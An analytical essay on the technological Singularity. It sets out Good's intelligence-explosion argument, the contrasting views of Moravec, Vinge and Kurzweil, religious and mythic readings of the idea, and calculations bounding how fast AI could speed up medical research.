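# Four Claims of the Singularity Movement: Technology Solves Problems, Humans Merge with Machines, the Aftermath Is Unpredictable, and It Is Inevitable

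## What the Singularity is and what the four claims say

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of understanding it fail. Most accounts expect that intelligence to come from computers, although some expect it from humans who have improved their own minds. Writers who predict the Singularity repeatedly make four claims: technology will solve humanity's problems, humans will merge with machines, nobody can foresee life afterwards, and the Singularity is inevitable. This list is a way of organizing a large literature rather than a formal creed, and the three authors who did most to make the claims known differ on every one.

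Hans Moravec is a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot* (1998), he calls intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and expects the future to belong to them.

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a science-fiction novelist and a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and feared that it might destroy the human race.

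The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology advances exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to match people at everything by 2029 and humans to merge with it by 2045.

### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function breaks down, most often because its value grows without limit. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. Steady exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. Kurzweil, whose case rests on exponential curves, accepts this and says only that the growth will look infinite from a limited standpoint.

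For a quantity to become infinite on a definite date, the doublings themselves must speed up. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the subject, quotes an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., comes to four years. At each doubling, the speed s after t years is

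s = 4 / (4 − t)

and this has a singularity at t = 4. Chalmers calls the process a "speed explosion". He grants that the laws of physics would stop it short of infinity, though perhaps only at a level far beyond human capacity.

Physicists also use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where quantities such as density become infinite or lose their meaning. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre past which an outside observer can see nothing. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the technological term to black holes rather than mathematics, while *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to both. Which picture a writer chooses matters more than where the term came from, because infinite values concern how fast something grows and a horizon concerns what an observer can know. A writer can accept either idea without the other.

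The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is by the mathematician John von Neumann, and it is known only from a friend's account. Ulam (1958), who had been his friend for 25 years, recalled in the obituary *John von Neumann* a conversation with him about technology's accelerating progress and the changes it brought to human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

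Ulam gives no date for the conversation and puts no quotation marks around the sentence, although he quotes von Neumann directly just before it. He was also working to a deadline, and told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the first draft was "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957). Later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Eden says von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity, but Ulam reported only the appearance of approaching one.

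"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term. Near such a point, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had this in mind. Vinge, who quotes the remark, thinks von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and that idea has a different source.

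### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers took the following argument from the paper.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
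2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

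The first round of improvement follows almost from the definition. If humans designed the machine, and the machine designs better than humans do, then it can design something better than itself. Humans did not design the second machine, so the second round needs a further assumption, that greater intelligence always brings enough extra design skill for another improvement. Even endless improvement need not amount to an explosion. If each machine gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. The argument also moves from what each machine could design to what it would design. Chalmers makes this step explicit by saying that the sequence appears if every machine does what it is capable of doing.

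Chalmers restated the argument so that a critic can see exactly which step to deny. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as superintelligence, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He sets generous time limits, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

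Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, a lack of inclination and active prevention. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single property on which people and machines can be compared, and Chalmers acknowledges that someone might reject this.

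Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already described machines that take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody needs to work. He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The docility condition in step 5 expresses the same worry about the explosion. Vinge includes that condition when he quotes the passage, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, so the conditional statement reads like a promise.

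### The four claims, weak and strong

Good's argument, if it succeeds, shows that machines will become far more intelligent than people. The four claims address the separate questions of whether people will benefit, whether they will take part, what will come next, and whether anyone could prevent the change.

Analysts divide the literature in other ways. Yudkowsky, whose scheme Chalmers reports, distinguishes the accelerating-change (Kurzweil), event-horizon (Vinge) and intelligence-explosion (Good) schools. Eden finds that all careful accounts share superintelligence, acceleration and a break with the past. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. These schemes mostly classify ideas of what the Singularity is, so they are compatible with a list of claims about its consequences and certainty.

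The problem-solver claim is that advancing technology, above all machine intelligence, will solve humanity's major problems, including disease, scarcity and death. In its weak version, technology will provide the means to solve many of these problems, and the result depends on how people build and govern it. In its strong version, technical progress will solve all of them by itself. Chalmers's view fits the weak version, because he lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty as potential benefits and includes the end of the human race among the potential dangers.

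The merger claim is that humans and machines will combine, so that what follows present-day humans is partly or wholly ourselves. In the weak version, some people will extend their minds or bodies with machines. In the strong version, humanity as a whole will become machines or part-machines, and individual people will survive the change. The word "ourselves" could mean the same individuals or only their successors. Parents may say that they live on in their children, but the parents still die, and a civilisation of machines that inherits human culture would continue humanity only in that looser sense.

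The unpredictability claim is that people today cannot foresee or understand what happens after the Singularity. The weak version is that nobody can predict details such as which inventions or institutions will appear, although it may be possible to rule some things out. The strong version is that people can know nothing about the period, because the concepts they would use no longer apply.

The fourth claim is that the Singularity is inevitable, whatever individuals or governments decide. In the weak version of this claim, the Singularity is likely if development continues, and in the strong version it is certain whatever anyone does. Someone who accepts only the weak version can consistently campaign to stop the research. Chalmers's conclusion also allows for such a campaign, since active prevention is one of his defeaters. Fisher and Severini make a similar distinction between "strong"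 believers, who treat a transformation of humanity as the direction of history, and "weak" ones, who treat it as probable.

### Where Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil stand

| Claim | Moravec | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solver | Yes, for a time: abundance and a comfortable retirement before humans fade away | No promise: a golden age is the best case, extinction a real possibility | Yes: an end to ageing and disease, and immortality as software |
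| Merger | Mostly no: machine descendants take over, though individuals may convert | One possible route, perhaps easier than pure AI, but not clearly safe | Yes: the merger is central to the Singularity |
| Unpredictability | Strong in principle, though he goes on to forecast | Strong in principle, with some guesses by analogy | Weak: hard to imagine, but he dates and describes it |
| Inevitability | Intelligent machines are inevitable, barring cataclysms | If it is possible at all, nobody can prevent it | Strong: it is humanity's destiny |

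*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes an economy in which robot companies pay taxes, the state distributes the money as pensions, and the retirement age gradually falls towards birth. Automated research would find a medical solution to every physical or mental complaint. The arrangement works only as long as voters defend it and the laws built into the robots hold, so Moravec is closer to the weak version of the problem-solver claim. The arrangement is also temporary. In the synopsis of *Robot*, "tame" superintelligences support people "for a while", but the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

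Moravec compares these machines at length to children who outlive their parents, though he also calls them "ourselves in more potent form", which sounds like a merger. Turning an existing person into a machine has a smaller role in the 1993 essay, as an escape clause. Anyone who takes it gives up the legal standing of a human being and leaves Earth with a severance payment.

Vinge could imagine a happy outcome, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows. He also thought things could be "pretty bad", and suggested that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for reaching superhuman ability by improving humans with computers, networks and interfaces, would be a safer route, but after reviewing the proposals he could say only that it might give people more options.

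Vinge's statements about what anyone can know vary in strength. Elon University reproduces a remark in which he calls things "completely unknowable beyond that point". His 1993 paper describes an "opaque wall across the future", yet it also describes minds that copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast connections. Moravec likewise calls the available tools for looking into the far future "totally inadequate", then devotes two chapters to what they suggest.

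Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever gets it first. Even governments in deadly fear of the Singularity, he argues, could not halt it. But he takes seriously the possibility that it is physically impossible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he says, computers in 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and hardware progress would level off before anything "woke up". Fisher and Severini class Vinge as a strong believer in inevitability, which is right about his view that people could not stop the Singularity but omits his doubt about whether it is feasible.

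Moravec allows a different exception, that cataclysms could prevent intelligent machines. He calls the machines themselves inevitable, and his synopsis does not use the word "Singularity".

Kurzweil comes closest to holding all four claims. His essay *Reinventing humanity* describes a "merger of man and machine" as a defining part of the Singularity, and the 2001 essay lists "immortal software-based humans" among the results. Fisher and Severini quote his description of the Singularity as "destiny". He holds the unpredictability claim least firmly. He says people will think in ways "we can scarcely even contemplate today", but he also sets a date for the event and expects the resulting intelligence to spread through the universe at the speed of light.

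## How Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil brought the claims to a wide public

In 1978 the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed Moravec's article "Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future", which introduced its readers to mind uploading, the copying of a brain's workings to a computer so that the mind continues there. Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* in 1988, and Oxford University Press published *Robot* in 1999. Moravec was no more cautious when he wrote for university presses. Coyne's *The singularity paradox* quotes a passage from *Mind Children* in which he expects "immense simulators" to bring back the dead.

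The books reached Moravec's own profession unevenly. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, describes a visit to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute after Moravec had left. Many people there told him they had never discussed the claims, but many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so the figure may not hold for roboticists in general.

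Vinge had reached the readers of *Analog* earlier, with fiction. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he recalled that the first story he sold in the United States, which *Analog* ran in 1966, was about intelligence amplification and ended with some of its radical consequences. He first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The earliest printed example in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* is his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In much of the column, Vinge complained as a novelist that nobody could realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future any more, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

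He then built novels around the problem. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people wake from suspended animation after about fifty million years and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, quotes a character who refuses to call this an extinction: "It was a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down". For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which won the Hugo Award, according to Locus, Vinge invented zones of space that limit how far technology can progress, so that he could write about characters present-day readers could understand.

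*Marooned in Realtime* also helped Vinge's best-known paper, *Technological Singularity* (1993), reach a magazine audience. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote in an introduction to the paper that the idea had "haunted" him since he read the novel. Brand invited Vinge to write for *Whole Earth Review* and learned that he had just presented a paper on the subject at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge revised the paper for the magazine. Later writers have emphasised the NASA connection. Kurzweil says that NASA organised the symposium, but Vinge says only that a NASA centre helped to sponsor it, and sponsorship did not commit the agency to a speaker's predictions. *Wired* interviewed Vinge in 1995. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database says he was a cult figure among internet veterans at the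 time because of his 1981 story *True Names*.

Kurzweil was known as an inventor before he became known for forecasts. The biography in his *Scientific American* article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* lists a machine that reads print aloud and a synthesizer that imitates a grand piano. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. In 2001 he wrote that he had found it difficult to look past this "event horizon" at the time, but that he now felt able to. He had therefore already moved away from the unpredictability claim when he wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which made him the public face of the idea.

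Kurzweil had earlier published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the 2001 essay, which he begins by promising the reader $40 trillion before admitting that authors will do almost anything to keep people's attention. The dust jacket of the 2005 book, whose text Coyne reproduces, makes the bolder claim that technology will reverse ageing, stop pollution, end hunger and poverty, and "turn even death into a soluble problem". A jacket is advertising and a poor guide to an author's considered view, but this one put the strong form of the claim that technology solves problems in front of people who never opened the book.

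Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. It sets out a scheme of six epochs, which Mareš (2026) summarises in *Technological Singularity*, a study of the Singularity as a cultural myth. Matter gives rise to life, life to brains and brains to technology. Biological and digital intelligence then merge, and in the last epoch intelligence spreads through the universe. Kurzweil places the present just before the merger. The subtitle changed from "When Humans Transcend Biology" in the 2005 book to "When We Merge with AI" in the sequel.

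Film and the press brought Kurzweil's ideas to people who did not read his books. Geraci reports that the 2009 Tribeca festival chose *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, as one of 24 films from more than 2,200. *Rolling Stone* profiled him the same year. The journalist did not share Kurzweil's views and quoted several opponents, but the article still brought his ideas to a new audience.

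The three authors also drew on one another. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where most participants accepted an estimate from *Mind Children* that hardware equal to the human brain was ten to forty years away. That means 2002 to 2032, which nearly matches Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030. Moravec later put a copy of Vinge's paper on his website with the material for *Robot*. Kurzweil's 2001 essay cites von Neumann, Good, and Vinge's novel and paper, and *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes him as the populariser of Moravec's work. Where the three agree, their views are therefore not three independent judgments, because they read each other and all extrapolated from the growth of computer hardware.

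### Charts, black holes, goldfish and dates

The typical Kurzweil illustration is a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. Suppose that a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every T years. Then

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

log N(t) = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2

The second equation describes a line with a constant slope, so Kurzweil tells his readers that "a straight line means exponential growth". He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found a line that curved upwards rather than a straight one. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

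A chart like this shows how one quantity changed over the years in which it was measured. Its shape also suggests that the line will continue and that enough calculations per dollar will produce intelligence, but each of those claims needs its own argument. Bruce Sterling, a science-fiction writer, joked in a 2004 talk that believers saw no need to persuade voters or raise funds because they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph".

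Kurzweil also tells readers that they live at a special place on the curve. He retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put the world halfway across the board, where the emperor starts to notice. Stephens quotes his phrase for the point where growth takes off, the "knee of the curve". But an exponential curve has no knee, and the place where it seems to bend depends on where the chart ends. On an ordinary chart that ends in 2001, the curve seems to turn upwards shortly before 2001, and on one that ends in 1950, shortly before 1950.

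Vinge took his central image from physics. In the *Omni* column, which SF Dictionary reproduces, he predicted a change as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole, meaning that nobody before the change can see what comes after it. The image also gives his prediction some of the authority of physics. But physicists derive black holes from the equations of general relativity, which they have tested in many other ways, and nobody has derived the technological Singularity from a comparable theory. Kurzweil uses the image more loosely. He defines the Singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history" and later in the same essay concedes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

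Vinge used comparisons with animals to make two points, one about power and one about understanding. Good had hoped the machine would be docile, but Vinge replied that it would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". To make the point about understanding, he compared people facing their successors to goldfish facing people. A goldfish has no idea what a mortgage is, so the comparison shows that one creature's affairs can be entirely beyond another's understanding. It only suggests that machines will be as far above people as people are above goldfish, and critics doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale in this way. Vinge acknowledged that he had little evidence about what would follow the Singularity, writing, "I have only analogies to point to".

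Vinge put dates on his forecast, which made it memorable and let readers check it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". That period has not yet ended. Mareš calls the forecast "remarkably prescient" because ChatGPT appeared about thirty years later. This judgement is premature, since Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era, and the first version of ChatGPT brought neither.

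A precise date also makes a forecast's method seem precise. Kurzweil said that his mathematical models had proved accurate for the 1990s, and he forecast that "by 2009, computers will disappear", with glasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto people's retinas. This had not happened by 2009, when people still used screens. The miss shows that a forecaster can follow a smooth trend in hardware and still be badly wrong about the products people will use, though one miss does not refute the models.

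### The Singularity as apocalypse and as myth

Scholars of religion have offered another explanation of why the books appealed to so many readers. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, promise that God will soon defeat evil, establish a purified kingdom and give the faithful glorified bodies in which to live there for ever. Geraci finds the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil and calls it "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson break it down into four beliefs:

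1. The universe is divided into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology.
2. People are alienated from their present condition, because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will overcome this condition.
4. Human beings will enter that world in a new form, by uploading their minds into machines.

They also see a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. Moravec likewise expects a comfortable retirement for humanity before machines displace biological life.

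The parallels are close, but Geraci also argues that these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture. His main evidence is a comparison with Japan. Shinto recognises a sacred power in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. He says that popular books on Japanese robotics discuss religion, but that their authors are not driven by religious impulses as Moravec and Kurzweil are. The comparison makes his explanation plausible but does not prove it, because Japan and the West also differ in their industries, films and publishing. Syed Mustafa Ali, a contributor to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, objects that the thesis neglects the history and politics of race and colonialism.

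The thesis fits some authors better than others. Geraci notes that Kurzweil describes his own work as a "spiritual quest". Vinge did not promise salvation, and he told Blaschke that he would rather keep the idea out of religion: "Religious claims do not need new clothing." But he ended his 1993 paper with a remark by the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond human comprehension.

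Mareš calls the Singularity a "cybercultural myth". He follows the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, for whom a myth is a living symbolic experience that lifts people out of ordinary life, so the term does not imply that the Singularity is false. Mareš identifies four motifs: a prophecy, a crisis of identity as humans lose their exclusive position, an in-between phase in which humanity changes, and a moment of salvation. Geraci's pattern centres on the hope of immortality, whereas Mareš's account also includes pessimists. He treats the "AI paradise" and the "cyber-apocalypse" as opposites that depend on each other, each making the other more vivid.

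This breadth makes the motifs less distinctive. Any forecast of a great change includes a prediction and a period of transition, so the first and third motifs would also fit a forecast of rapid climate change. Salvation is more distinctive, but the pessimistic version lacks it. Mareš argues that telling the story can serve the interests of technology companies and put off present crises "to a time that may never come".

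Sympathisers had noticed the religious appeal much earlier. In 1998 a group of writers and researchers, most of them friendly to the idea, commented on Vinge's paper, and Mareš cites their discussion as evidence of doubt within the movement. The science-fiction novelist David Brin placed Vinge in a long line of dreamers who had hoped to transcend the human condition. Earlier dreamers had put their faith in Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power or space colonies, often with some contempt for the society around them. Brin still thought a singularity very likely, partly because he found the alternative "too awful to accept", although the history he described should have made him suspicious of such reasoning.

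Damien Broderick, who wrote a book on the subject, regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to those of religious prophets. He also passed on a warning from the researcher Anders Sandberg that people who treat the Singularity as an all-powerful destiny stop asking questions about it and come to feel helpless. The philosopher Max More saw in the idea "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" and thought its strong appeal called for extra scrutiny. He also argued on economic grounds that even a superintelligence would need money, cooperation and time to carry out physical work, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

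Kurzweil replies to the comparison with religion by pointing to his data. When the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision in 2008, Kurzweil answered that computing power had long grown exponentially and that his critics were thinking linearly. According to Mareš, Kurzweil also wants readers to take his conclusions as strictly scientific and expects change to come through many small steps. His reply is a reasonable defence of his forecasts about computers, but it supports his promises of immortality less well, because measuring processor speed cannot establish that a copied mind would be the same person.

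The claims' resemblance to religion does not show whether they are true. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of its origin. Religions have promised to heal the sick for thousands of years, and vaccination still eradicated smallpox. Similarly, comparing a warning about dangerous machines to Armageddon does not refute it.

The resemblance can explain the claims' popularity. If people would welcome a promise of eternal life whether or not it were true, the number of believers is no evidence that it is true. Readers also have reason to look for steps in the argument that rest on hope instead of evidence. Geraci says that the promises matter to public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

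### From readers to a movement

The first organised audience was the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists who wanted to overcome the limits of human lifespan and intelligence. They were transhumanists, who hold more broadly that people can and should use technology to escape such limits. More, a leading Extropian, recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he read *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989. In 1991 an Extropian writer who called himself Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity.

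The word "Singularitarian" soon came to mean an activist. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 1998 that his T-shirts read "Singularity 2005" and that the year was a target, not a prediction. In 2000 he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which requires followers to work towards the Singularity as well as believe in it. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to make the Singularity arrive sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and turned to the problem of making AI friendly. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development.

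Kurzweil's definition requires much less. In the 2005 book, as Coyne quotes it, a singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". A person could meet that standard without joining anything or trying to change the outcome. Estimates of the movement's size therefore depend heavily on the definition used.

Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's research park in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Geraci considers it the most dramatic proof of the movement's influence. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, and Kurzweil's books served as textbooks. But the courses covered ten subjects, including energy, medicine, law and finance, and the university promised executives a view of the next five to ten years. Many students may have come for the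 business advice or the contacts. Vinge gave a talk there on group minds in 2012, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In 2007 he had given a talk to the Long Now Foundation entitled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Governments and engineers also took notice. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil "and others" with doubling federal spending on nanotechnology, though he does not separate out Kurzweil's part. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the National Science Foundation, co-edited two volumes on enhancing human abilities and was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hopes to make mind uploading possible.

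In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. Geraci counts the report as a sign of influence because the editors thought the subject worth debating. The report is good evidence both that engineers had heard of the idea and that most of the experts the magazine asked did not believe it.

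The ideas have since become familiar in the companies that build AI. Kurzweil was working at Google by 2013. Mareš writes that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman work in a setting where hopes of technological redemption help justify investment. He also cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group singularitarianism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They contend that these beliefs drive the race to build human-level AI and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Mareš gives no example of a company making a decision because of these beliefs, and the prospect of profit could explain much of the same investment.

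## The claim that technology will solve humanity's problems

The dust jacket that promised an end to hunger, pollution and death left no room for an argument. Kurzweil and other optimists do have one, although they seldom set out its premises separately:

1. Humanity's major problems persist because people lack the knowledge or skill to solve them.
2. Greater intelligence will supply that knowledge and skill.
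3. People or machines will build the solutions and share them with everyone who needs them.
4. The new problems that the solutions create will be smaller than the problems they solve.

The strong version of the claim, that technical progress solves everything by itself, requires all four premises to hold for every major problem. The weak version requires only the first two to hold for many problems, provided that people can bring about the third and fourth by building and governing the technology well. If a government gave a cure only to its own citizens, that would refute the strong version but not the weak one.

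### Kurzweil's promise and Vinge's doubts

*The Singularity Is Nearer* argues that a field starts to improve exponentially once it becomes an information technology. For medicine, this means researchers can read, simulate and edit biology as data. Kurzweil expects them to test drugs on simulated patients within hours, and later to send microscopic robots into the body to repair it. He thinks solar power will keep getting cheaper until clean energy is abundant, and that automated farming and 3D printing will then make food, clothing and housing affordable for everyone. He ultimately proposes mind uploading to overcome any remaining causes of death.

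Kurzweil's most exact promise concerns ageing. He predicts that the most diligent and well-informed people will reach longevity escape velocity around 2030. At that point, medical progress adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so someone who expects to live 20 more years would still expect at least 20 more a year later. Accidents and violence could still kill them. If a person's risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand each year, their remaining life expectancy would always be about a thousand years, but they would have only an even chance of surviving the next 693.

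Past progress was much slower than this. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 40 years to about 75 during the twentieth century, according to the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. That is about 0.35 years per calendar year, and most of the gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. In US life tables, remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose only from about 12 years in 1900 to about 18 in 2000, or 0.06 years per calendar year. Progress for 65-year-olds would have to become about 17 times faster to reach escape velocity by Kurzweil's date, which is about four years away as of December 2026.

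It would also be hard to know whether anyone had reached escape velocity, because a trial cannot show directly that a drug adds decades of life until decades have passed. Amodei therefore guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment early. He says escape velocity might follow once AI has helped raise the human lifespan to 150, but that there is no guarantee it is biologically possible.

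Vinge described the happy outcome as vividly as Kurzweil did. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. A world of such machines would be "filled with benevolent gods". But he doubted that this would happen, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous models. Besides human extinction, he listed the possibility that governments would decide they no longer needed citizens. He also feared that human-like minds might survive only as components of larger machines, with a single-minded dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". Vinge thus accepts the second premise completely but denies that the third and fourth follow from it.

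### How much faster thinking speeds up a cure

Kurzweil and Vinge both treat a shortage of intelligence as the main limit on progress. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's paper, More objected that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments, wait for the results and get help from slower minds. He thought a few such minds would hardly change the world, and that millions working together would bring swift progress but no sudden break. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He accepted that physical change could come faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics existed before the superintelligence did. Kurzweil expects medical nanotechnology in the 2030s, well before the 2045 date he gives for the merger, so he and More disagree partly about the order in which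 inventions will arrive.

A short calculation shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of the time needed to develop a cure, and that AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster. If the experiments, trials and manufacturing take as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/1000)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. The law gives the following results for a project that now takes ten years.

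| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking time with AI | Time for everything else | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 5 years | about 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 days | 1 year | about 10 |
| 0.99 | 4 days | 5 weeks | about 91 |

In the top row, an AI that thought a million times faster would save less than two further days. Drug development seems to be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, a leading developer of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, thought that some stages of work on a new molecule might take one year instead of about four. That would shorten a ten-year programme to seven years, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Knudsen and Amodei agreed that clinical trials, patient observation and biological validation make it hard to complete an entire programme in less than several years.

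Amodei gives the fullest account of what else has to speed up. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works ten to a hundred times faster than a person and runs in millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, and equally the idea that it would add very little. He prefers to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, he lists five things that can hold intelligence back:

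- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what anyone may do, as in clinical trials.
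- Physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light, that no intelligence can change.

Only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei expects AI to find ways round the other limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. In terms of the calculation, AI would then shorten the waiting as well as the thinking. If everything other than thinking goes k times faster, the formula becomes

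S = 1 / ((1 − f)/k + f/1000)

Amodei guesses that AI will speed up biology tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If biologists spend half their time waiting for experiments and trials (f = 0.5), that speed-up requires AI to cut the waiting to about a fifth of its current length (k ≈ 5).

He bases this on a small class of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, that drive most of the progress in biology. He thinks about one appears each year, and that a few researchers make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone used it as a general editing tool. The CRISPR case is good evidence that a lack of ideas sometimes delayed progress. The argument from repeated success is weaker, because a researcher who makes one great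 discovery also attracts money, equipment and talented students, which make a second more likely.

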